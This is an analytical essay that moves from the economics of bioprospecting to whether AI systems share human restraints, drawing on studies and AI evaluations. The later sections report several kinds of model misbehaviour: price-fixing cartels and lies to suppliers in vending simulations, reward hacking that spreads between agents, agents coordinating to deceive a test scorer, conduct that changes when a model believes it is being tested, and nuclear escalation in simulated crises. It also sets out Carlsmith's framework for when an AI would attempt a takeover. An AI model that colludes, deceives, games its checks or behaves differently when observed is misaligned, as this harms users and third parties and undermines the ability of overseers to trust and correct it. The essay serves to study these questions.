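Bioprospecting is the search of wild organisms for useful compounds or genes. Few people object to its goal, whereas many object to poison gas or landmines, and it has often succeeded. In 1997 the economist David Simpson wrote in Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* that nearly 25% of prescription medicines in the United States contained active ingredients derived from plants. The rosy periwinkle of Madagascar, for example, yielded treatments for leukemia. Millions of species remain untested, and many are losing their habitats to farms and cities. Drug companies spend little on searching these species or paying landowners to leave the forest standing, though we would expect them to spend more on both if the species held such valuable information.

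### What one more species is worth

Simpson and Sedjo (1996) make the inefficiency inference openly in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*. They argue that if one more species were worth much to researchers, researchers would already have invested in testing it. They also rely on a model of the search that they built with Reid and published in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (Simpson, Sedjo and Reid, 1996).

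In the model, a company looks for a drug by testing one species after another. Each test costs *c* and has the same chance *p* of success, and a success pays *R*. The company needs to find the drug only once. Suppose that it has *n* species to test and conservationists save one more, which goes to the back of the line. The company will reach that species only if all the others fail, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testing it is then worth *pR* − *c* on average. To a single search, the extra species is therefore worth

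(*pR* − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the figures that Simpson and colleagues used: 250,000 plant species, each with a 12 in a million chance of success, a cost of $3,600 per test, and a payoff of $450 million per success. A test returns $5,400 on average, or $1,800 after its cost. The chance that all 250,000 species fail is about 5%, so one more species adds only $90 to the value of the search. Searching the whole collection is worth about $143 million.

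With 10.52 searches a year forever and a discount rate of 10%, the extra species is worth about $9,400. But preserving one more hectare saves only about 0.002 of a species even in western Ecuador, the richest region in the data, so a drug company should pay at most about $21 to protect a hectare there.

A higher chance of success does not make an extra species more valuable. If the chance doubles to 24 in a million, each test is worth more, but the company will almost certainly find the drug before it reaches the last species, so the extra species is worth only $18 to a search. If the chance falls to 9 in a million, the extra species is worth $47, and below 8 in a million no test is worth its cost. Simpson and colleagues chose 12 in a million because it gives the extra species nearly the highest possible value. Useful compounds are either so common that an extra species is redundant, as with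 caffeine, which occurs in both tea and coffee, or so rare that the extra species probably contains none.

In *Bioprospecting*, the biologist Richard Firn (2003) argued that returns are low because any one molecule, whether made by a plant or a chemist, is unlikely to have a strong effect on a particular target. Companies therefore have to screen a great many molecules, and laboratories can supply that many without an expedition.

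This inefficiency answer is narrow. It explains why a company would not pay to protect one more hectare, but nature as a whole could still be very valuable to the drug industry. People pay little for an extra glass of water, although they could not live without water. The model also includes only companies' earnings. Simpson and Sedjo acknowledge that patients gain from new drugs in ways companies cannot charge for, so the same hectare could be worth more to the public.

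### Searchers who know where to look

Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that nobody searches a huge collection by testing it in random order. Biologists know that plants, which cannot run away, make more chemical defenses than animals do, and that relatives of a useful species are promising. One company found a promising anticoagulant after screening the venom of only 70 snake species. The US National Park Service was granting about 25 permits a year to collect samples at Yellowstone, whose hot springs contain unusual bacteria. Companies would have little reason to concentrate on one park if every place were equally promising.

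Rausser and Small assumed that the chance of success differs between places and that the company searches the most promising ones first. A promising place is then worth more because it may spare the company a long search elsewhere. In their numerical example, a hectare in western Ecuador is worth about $9,000, which could be enough to keep it from becoming farmland. They offered the figure as an illustration rather than an estimate.

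Costello and Ward then checked how much of the gap between $21 and $9,177 comes from better search. They changed the assumptions of the first model one at a time until they reproduced the second.

| What Rausser and Small did differently | Effect on the value of a hectare |
|---|---|
| Counted 39,605 species in 18 threatened regions, instead of 250,000 worldwide | × 12.5 |
| Assumed that species increase in proportion to area, so each extra hectare saves more of them | × 4 |
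| Assumed about 26 searches a year instead of 10.5 | × 2.5 |
| Set the cost of testing a species at $914 instead of $3,600 | × 2.5 |
| Made a small error in discounting | × 1.1 |
| Let some places be richer than others | × 1.2 |
| Searched the best places first | × 1.04 |

Almost all of the gap comes from assumptions unrelated to search order. When Costello and Ward made the company search at random, western Ecuador's figure fell only to $8,836, and even searching the worst places first left it at $8,455. The largest difference is the number of species. Rausser and Small made species scarce by leaving out all those that live elsewhere, although a company could find its drug in any of them.

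Neither side had defended its figures in detail, so Costello and Ward collected ranges for each figure from published research and laboratories. The average estimate for the richest region was $1.23 a hectare. It rose to $14 when they assumed that searchers knew which species were most promising and tested those first. Knowledge can therefore raise the value by a large percentage and still leave it far too low to compete with farming. Without that knowledge, the estimate reached about $300 a hectare only when every assumption favored a high value.

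The value also depends on how many species are left. If only 62,500 plant species survived, the average estimate for the richest land would rise to $700 a hectare. Anyone who destroyed habitats because their market price was low would be relying on a price that holds only while species are plentiful.

### Permission and payment

Companies have also had to deal with the people who live where the species are. In 1991 Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio) agreed to give the drug company Merck exclusive access to its collections in return for about $1 million, help with research and a promise of royalties. INBio's director predicted that Costa Rica would soon earn more from bioprospecting than the $300 million a year it earned from coffee.

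Simpson's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, describes what happened next. The agreement ended without a major drug, and in 2011 Merck gave its samples away. By 2013 INBio was asking the public for donations to pay its staff. Other large companies, including Eli Lilly and Bristol-Myers Squibb, also gave up their international searches. INBio did have one success with a different partner, the biotechnology company Diversa, which in 2005 announced two products from Costa Rican species, an enzyme for processing cotton and a fluorescent protein.

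Merck had permission to search, so legal barriers don't explain why it found so little. But one failure is weak evidence that there was little to find. Under the 1996 figures, a company that tests 10,000 species for one purpose has only an 11% chance of success. The departure of several companies is better evidence of low returns, although they may all have been reacting to the same controversy. Activists were already accusing Merck of "biopiracy", the theft of a country's biological heritage. Simpson thinks that if Merck had found a blockbuster drug, it probably could not have satisfied its shareholders, its Costa Rican partners and the activists at once. Simpson has an interest in the failure because it fits the 1996 model, but the point about activists counts against a purely economic explanation.

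The US government sponsored a project to collect and test plant samples from an area of the Mexican state of Chiapas where many Maya people live. Indigenous groups protested that they had not given their consent, and the partners dissolved the project three years into a planned five. Because objections over consent ended the project, its end is almost no evidence about what medicines the plants might have yielded.

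Treaties have since turned such objections into law. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognized countries' rights over their genetic resources. Some called it a "grand bargain", the consultant Sarah Laird recounts. Richer countries wanted conservation and continued access for their researchers, and poorer ones wanted a share of the benefits. Under the more detailed Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in 2010, a company must get consent before it uses a country's genetic resources, where the country requires it, and the two sides must agree on how to share what the company earns.

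Even a small legal cost could stop a search. In the 1996 model, each test is worth $1,800 more than it costs, so if permits and negotiations added $1,800 per species, the company would have no reason to test anything. This cost is tiny compared with a $450 million drug, but it would make the company give up a search worth $143 million. Abolishing the permits, however, would hardly change what the company would pay to protect one more hectare. Legal costs could therefore be a good explanation for why companies search so little, but the abundance of species better explains why they don't pay for forests.

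Poor coordination among countries also keeps payments down. Simpson points out that no company will pay much for samples from Costa Rica if equally promising ones are available from Nicaragua or Cameroon. Like Mohseni's suppliers, the countries could get a good price together but undercut one another. And a company may not need samples at all, since public databases offer free genetic sequences from many organisms.

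Governments created the Cali Fund in 2024 to collect payment for that use. It asks companies in industries such as drugs and cosmetics to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, and half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the UN had hoped for $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By October 20, 2026, about 20 months after the fund opened, it had received $7,085. *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists all three contributors: Prozomix ($5,000), E-BIOM ($1,085) and TierraViva AI ($1,000).

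Payment is voluntary, and companies that pay nothing can use the same data. At the suggested rate, a company with $10 billion in revenue would contribute $10 million. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. The drug industry's trade association calls the rates "commercially unrealistic" and argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data. Some of these complaints may be fair, but a company that valued the data highly would also have reason not to pay, since it can use them for free. The empty fund is therefore very poor evidence about what the data are worth.

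Governments have not yet made it much harder to avoid paying. At the UN Convention on Biological Diversity's conference in Armenia in October 2026, the president's draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to develop the fund further.

### What better search changes

AI has recently made parts of this search much more productive. In *Deep learning reveals antibiotics in the archaeal proteome* (2025), Marcelo Torres, Fangping Wan and César de la Fuente-Nunez used AI to look for antibiotics in the protein sequences of archaea, single-celled organisms that often live in extreme environments. They made 80 of the molecules the AI picked out, and 93% were active against bacteria in the laboratory. In a study of animal venoms published the same year, Changge Guan, Torres and colleagues made 58 candidates, and 53 were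 active against bacteria.

These rates are not comparable with the 1996 model's 12 in a million, because they apply to molecules that an AI had already selected from a vast number, and because a molecule that kills bacteria in a dish is still far from being an approved medicine. Costello and Ward cite an average of seven and a half years from the start of clinical trials to approval, and faster searching does not shorten the trials. But the results support Rausser and Small's claim that good searchers do not have to search at random. They are also evidence that people had overlooked useful information that was already available. Companies that left the field in the 1990s may have been right about what they could find at the time, but the fact that they left was poor evidence of what a better searcher could find.

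Better search can make the sources more or less valuable. If tests were free in the 1996 model, an extra species would be worth about $270 to a search instead of $90, and a hectare in western Ecuador would be worth about $62. If a company also got better at recognizing useful compounds, so that twice as many species yielded a success, the extra species would be worth only $27, because the company would rarely need it. More searches would raise the value of the sources, and a company with ten times as many uses for natural compounds would value each hectare ten times as much.

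Rausser and Small found that cheaper testing lowers the value of a promising place when other species are plentiful. Suppose one sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a drug, while each of an unlimited supply of ordinary samples has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If a test costs $1,000, finding the drug among the ordinary samples will cost $100 million on average. Testing the promising sample first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving that sum, so it is worth $100,000, or $99,000 after paying for the test. If AI cuts the cost of a test to $10, the promising sample is worth only $990. The price of the drug does not affect these values, as long as the search is worthwhile.

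AI might also get better at telling promising samples from ordinary ones. In Rausser and Small's model, that would raise the value of the best places and lower the value of all the others.

### Farber's argument about smarter agents

The law professor Dan Farber suggests that AIs with superhuman intelligence and goals of their own might care about the environment, whatever those goals were. *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?*, a 2018 Legal Planet post that Farber calls speculative, argues that a thing becomes more valuable to those who can do more with it, as oil did when people learned to run engines on it. A jungle or a coral reef contains an enormous amount of data in its organisms' DNA and interactions. A smarter agent could use more of that data, perhaps for chemical engineering or to improve its own design. Even an agent with no immediate use for the data would see that it might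 be useful later and would not destroy it needlessly.

If Farber is right, humans neglect ecosystems partly because their abilities are limited, and an unconstrained optimizer would protect what humans let disappear. The antibiotic results give some support to the first claim. A more capable agent would probably also have many more uses for natural compounds, the only change in the 1996 model that clearly raises the value of a hectare.

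An agent that wants information can copy it and then do without the source. Suppose a forest contains information worth 5,000 to an AI, and the AI could gain 100 a year by using the land for something else. If a thorough record of the forest costs 500, the AI can make one before deciding what to do with the land. After that, the forest is worth keeping only for what the record misses. If that is worth 60 a year, the AI clears the land, because the other use is worth more. Some information has already outlasted its source. In 2024, de la Fuente-Nunez's group reported finding antibiotic candidates in the protein sequences of extinct animals, including the woolly mammoth, and some of them worked in mice.

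Farber could reply that no record would be complete. A DNA sequence leaves out most of how animals behave and how species depend on one another, and living populations keep evolving. Extinction is also permanent, so an agent unsure of what it will need has a good reason to wait. This reply is strong for an AI that can easily spare the land, but it justifies keeping only part of nature. Under the rule Simpson and colleagues used to relate species numbers to area, a tenth of a forest can hold about 56% of its species, and a hundredth about 32%, so an AI that wanted the data could clear most of the forest and still have a great deal to study.

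Oil became more valuable when people found a use for it, but that use was burning it. Even a source worth keeping may fare badly. Drug companies value horseshoe crabs for a substance in their blood that detects bacterial contamination in injectable medicines. For decades, suppliers have caught the crabs, drained some of their blood and returned them to the sea, where a fraction of them die. Chemists have since developed a synthetic substitute, and as companies adopt it, fewer crabs will be bled. But the companies will also lose their commercial reason to care whether the crabs survive. This is the usual risk for a creature that is protected only while it serves someone else's purpose better than the alternatives.

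## Whether AI systems are held back by the same things

Drug companies that no longer need horseshoe crab blood may still treat the crabs decently because the law requires it or customers would object to cruelty. An AI with no use for a forest or a person's work would need a similar reason to leave the forest or the person alone. People who agree on why humans avoid a strategy can still disagree on whether an AI would have such a reason. An AI bound by human restraints may avoid a strategy even when it is efficient, but if those restraints don't bind AI systems, human behavior is a poor guide to whether an AI would use the strategies that people avoid because of them.

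### Inhibitions as part of the calculation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a framework for judging when an AI would seek power in harmful ways. His main example is a takeover of the world, but the framework also covers lesser acts, such as interfering with a shutdown or deceiving people. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, consider plans for taking power, and care about results far enough ahead for those plans to be useful. An AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. But Thompson's model suggests that a short horizon is also dangerous, because an impatient AI has less reason to spare people who could produce more for it later.

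An AI that meets these conditions will make the attempt only if its incentives also favor it. Carlsmith considers how much the AI values success, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, and how good its best harmless alternative is. The remaining factor is inhibition, or how strongly the AI objects to the steps the attempt would require.

Suppose an AI is considering an unlawful attempt at something. Success is worth 100 to it, failure is worth −20, and the best lawful alternative is worth 40. With a 60% chance of success, the attempt is worth 52 on average, 12 more than the alternative, so an inhibition that lowers its value by 15 is enough to prevent it. With a 40% chance, the attempt is worth only 28, and the AI would obey the law without any inhibition. With a 95% chance, the attempt is worth 94, and the same inhibition no longer prevents it. Someone who watched the AI while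 its chances rose from 40% to 60% would see it obey the law throughout and could not tell that the inhibition had become necessary.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover relies heavily on assuming that an AI could succeed very easily and in many ways. An AI inhibited from using one method would then just choose another. If success is less certain and the AI has few methods available, even fairly imprecise training against deception or harm might be enough to prevent a takeover.

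The restraints on humans affect different parts of this calculation, so an AI could escape one and still be subject to another.

| What restrains people | What it changes in the calculation | When it might not restrain an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Inhibition | Training did not instill it, or it does not cover the act |
| Legal penalty | The value of failure | The authorities can take away nothing that matters to the AI's goal |
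| Need for willing helpers | The chance of success | Machines can do the helpers' work |
| Retaliation by rivals | The value of both success and failure | Rivals cannot reach the AI, or it has little to lose |
| Lack of skill | The chance of success | The AI is more skilled than people are |

### Conscience

An inhibition can influence an AI's choices even if the AI feels no guilt. Language models learn from a large amount of human writing, which contains moral rules and many examples of people breaking them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research showing that the models reproduce some patterns of human judgment, including conformity to a group. Developers then train the models further, rewarding some behaviors and discouraging others. Some companies publish the rules they want their models to follow, but a model's real motives may not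 match those rules, as Carlsmith notes about OpenAI's.

People's moral objections can also restrain an AI that doesn't share them, just as Californians who don't mind horsemeat can't order it because other voters found it disgusting. A developer that finds its model fixing prices can retrain or withdraw it, and customers who disapprove can switch to another company. This restraint lasts only as long as humans can change or replace the model.

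Most human adults share at least a rough set of moral inhibitions, whatever country they grew up in, but AI systems have no such common minimum. A developer can give a model strong inhibitions, weak ones, or inhibitions about the wrong things, and every copy of the model will have them.

### Legal penalty

A court can't imprison an AI, and the AI's owner pays any fine. A penalty deters the AI only if it interferes with the AI's goal, for instance by shutting the AI down or taking away money or computing power it would have used.

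Current models respond to the threat of some penalties. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions listed forbidden conduct and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the drop may have come from the clearer rules rather than the threat. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and stricter instructions made four models cheat more.

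An AI's chance of being detected could be higher or lower than a person's. A developer that records everything an AI does might detect nine thefts in ten, but only one in five once the records grow too long to check. The same fine could then deter theft at first but not later.

Shutting down one copy of a model may hardly affect a goal that a thousand other copies are still pursuing. But if the developer responds to one copy's offense by retraining all of them, that copy risks much more than a human thief does.

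### Willing helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. AI systems that did the work of those others would remove that protection.

How much protection is lost when AI systems replace people depends on whether the AI systems would also refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 go along is about 12%. Now suppose 20 copies of one model do the same work, and there is a 10% chance that its developer trained it to refuse. The copies all behave alike, so the chance that they all go along is 90%. This similarity could be an advantage if the developer made refusal reliable, because every copy would then refuse.

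AI systems have sometimes helped one another in ways nobody authorized. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Agents that can exchange that many messages may find partners more easily than the settlers who could not agree on how to fund a campaign. Agents can still betray one another, as some did in the vending machine experiments described below.

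### Retaliation by rivals

Fear of retaliation, which can deter the use of nuclear weapons, can also restrain an agent with no conscience, as long as it has something to lose. For an AI, that would include data centers, electricity and the people or machines that maintain them. Barnett expects AIs to face rivals of comparable strength for a long time, in which case fear of retaliation would continue to restrain them.

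An AI may be harder to threaten than a government. Goldstein notes that it may have no civilians to protect, and it might survive an attack if it has copies elsewhere. But other AIs may be better than humans at detecting an attack and responding quickly. An AI that overrates its own strength may start a fight that a better-informed one would avoid.

### Lack of skill

Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in February 2026 with 153 novices in a real biology laboratory. Help from AI models released by mid-2025 did not significantly change how many novices completed a core set of tasks. This suggests that practical skill still limited what people could do with those models. The trial does not rule out a small benefit, and developers have since released much stronger models.

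Present-day models are also limited by a lack of business skill. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led the ranking in September 2026, averaged $15,515, about a quarter of that. The models probably miss most of the remaining profit because of poor judgment rather than scruples.

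This restraint is weakening quickly. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 averaged $35 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. In mathematics, AI systems have solved famous problems that human experts could not.

### Fixing prices

Sellers who agree to keep prices high can usually earn more than sellers who compete, so most countries forbid such agreements. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which simple programs that learned by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Each program learned to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of its own, then gradually return to the high price. The programs had no information about competition law and no moral constraints, so in this narrow setting they came close to being unconstrained optimizers.

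In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues asked language models to set prices in simulated markets. The models reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions affected how far above.

Andon Labs' arena version of the vending test gives models more freedom by letting several of them run machines at the same location and email one another. In an early round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel, Futurism reported. In a later one, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 wrote to one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were paying $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others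 agreed, Sol charged $2.14, Reece (2026) notes in a summary of TechCrunch's report.

If 90 customers a day split evenly among the three machines, each seller would make 65 cents on 30 bottles, or $19.50. If undercutting the others by one cent brought Sol all 90 customers, it would make $57.60. Members of an AI cartel therefore have the same incentive to undercut each other as members of a human one. The others can cut their prices too, so the extra profit may not last.

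Andon Labs reported in September 2026 that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol, which competed against Opus 5.5 in four arena games, did not collude either.

A historian usually has to guess whether human sellers left a strategy unused because it was unknown, unprofitable or forbidden. Opus 5.5 wrote out its reasoning, so we know it considered price-fixing and rejected it. Written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behavior, but the change from one version to the next makes ignorance an even less likely explanation.

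Opus 5.5 was less honest with its suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok refused most customers' refund requests.

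Lying was profitable in the case of the soda, but GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, earned the most overall. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. A model can therefore earn more than its rivals without lying, although Astra might have earned still more if it had lied. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but both figures come from runs without competitors, so refusing to join cartels cannot explain the difference.

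### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) tested models in a setting where human restraint has been unusually strong. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as descriptions, with no numbers to show how extreme each was.

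Payne reports how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how often GPT-5.2 chose to start a full nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's cases. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once.

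Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not stop the models from escalating. The rates are much higher than those of real leaders and of the players in American crisis games. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

The models still had some inhibitions. Claude threatened strategic attack in most of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war, and Payne thinks it had learned this limit. GPT-5.2 often stated the aim of confining its strikes to military targets. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios. But GPT-5.2's reluctance seems to have been like a penalty that a large enough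 benefit could outweigh, whereas Claude's refusal to start an all-out war looks more like a prohibition.

Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. High credibility on both sides also sped up conflicts instead of deterring them. If stronger models reason the same way, fear of retaliation may restrain them less than it would a careful human leader.

In 329 turns of play, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list of options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The most accommodating action the models took was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7% of their choices. AI systems, like people, can leave a strategy unused for reasons unrelated to its merits. These models may have overvalued their reputations, or their training may have made them neglect concessions. The inefficiency inference would lead us to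 conclude that concessions were useless in these games, even if one of these was the real reason.

### Cheating on a task

Developers often reward a model for passing an automatic check, so a model can learn to pass the check without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. AISI, which tests AI for the British government, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

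Vaid studied how such cheating spreads in 17 experiments, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit a correct program anyway, or it could cheat by writing code to get past the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

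The agents may have learned from the record how to cheat, or they may have concluded from it that cheating was acceptable. In the terms used for human strategies, the first would be an end to ignorance and the second a weakened constraint. One comparison favors the second explanation. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, although none had seen a cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. But the agents could also have inferred from the sentence that cheating would succeed, which is a reason to cheat even for an agent that does not care about permission.

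Some evidence also supports the first explanation. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Those 59 had learned a method that worked on the test, and the reviewer's disapproval did not deter them.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating by the end of the first problem, compared with 30% without warnings. In these networks, cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

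People also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it, so this restraint resembles a human norm. Because the restraint is weak, it is hard to know what to infer when AIs don't adopt a strategy. Someone who tested these agents one at a time would have found that they rarely cheat, and would have been badly wrong to expect the same of them in a team.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking with slightly older models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

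Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety, published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models on how often they cheat in ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Faisal reports from the same test.

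| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the plausible ranges are wide: for Opus 5.5, for example, 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance, and models from the same company differ widely. Some of the most capable models cheated least, so more capable models are not necessarily less restrained.

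A low rate on one test also doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices and reported the faulty programming test, but it lied to its suppliers. Human norms can be just as inconsistent.

### Whether conduct in tests carries over

Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes what happened when a researcher added a sentence to the instructions for one task, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 changed little, from 57% to 53%. The finding is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on a single task. If it holds more widely, some of the newest models' restraint depends on whether they think anyone is watching. That would make them more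 like Holmes's bad man, who obeys to stay out of trouble, than like someone with a conscience. The added sentence might also have reduced cheating by making it clearer what the user wanted.

Anthropic's published principles ask Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that 43% of transcripts in the company's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, which one would need to know to correct for it.

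Suspicion can also make a model less competent. A model that hesitates to do business because it expects a trick shows neither conscience nor good judgment. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled the paper about the test and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It also placed small orders and bargained weakly.

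Tests can also make models look worse than they are. A person who bluffs at poker or launches missiles in a video game may be honest and peaceful in everyday life. The models in Payne's study were playing national leaders in a contest that one side would win, and they may have treated it as a game. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that a co-founder of Andon Labs doubts that this excuses the models, because they may not distinguish simulation from reality as reliably as human players do.

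Some misconduct during tests has already gone beyond simulation and had consequences outside the test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that British government testers found agents powered by the two companies' models had taken unauthorized actions online. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages during the July cybersecurity test also attacked a real company, Hugging Face. These incidents are too few to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

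Present-day models are therefore not the unconstrained optimizer of the argument. Such an agent would not turn down price-fixing about thirty times on principle, or report a faulty test when cheating was easier and likely to succeed. It would also be a better optimizer, readily offering a small concession whenever that served its goal. Models have inhibitions, partly learned from people, that vary between models, between tasks and sometimes with a single sentence in the instructions. Developers can strengthen or weaken them from one version to the next. Expecting a future AI to avoid a profitable strategy out of conscience means predicting how its developer will train it and whether the training will work.
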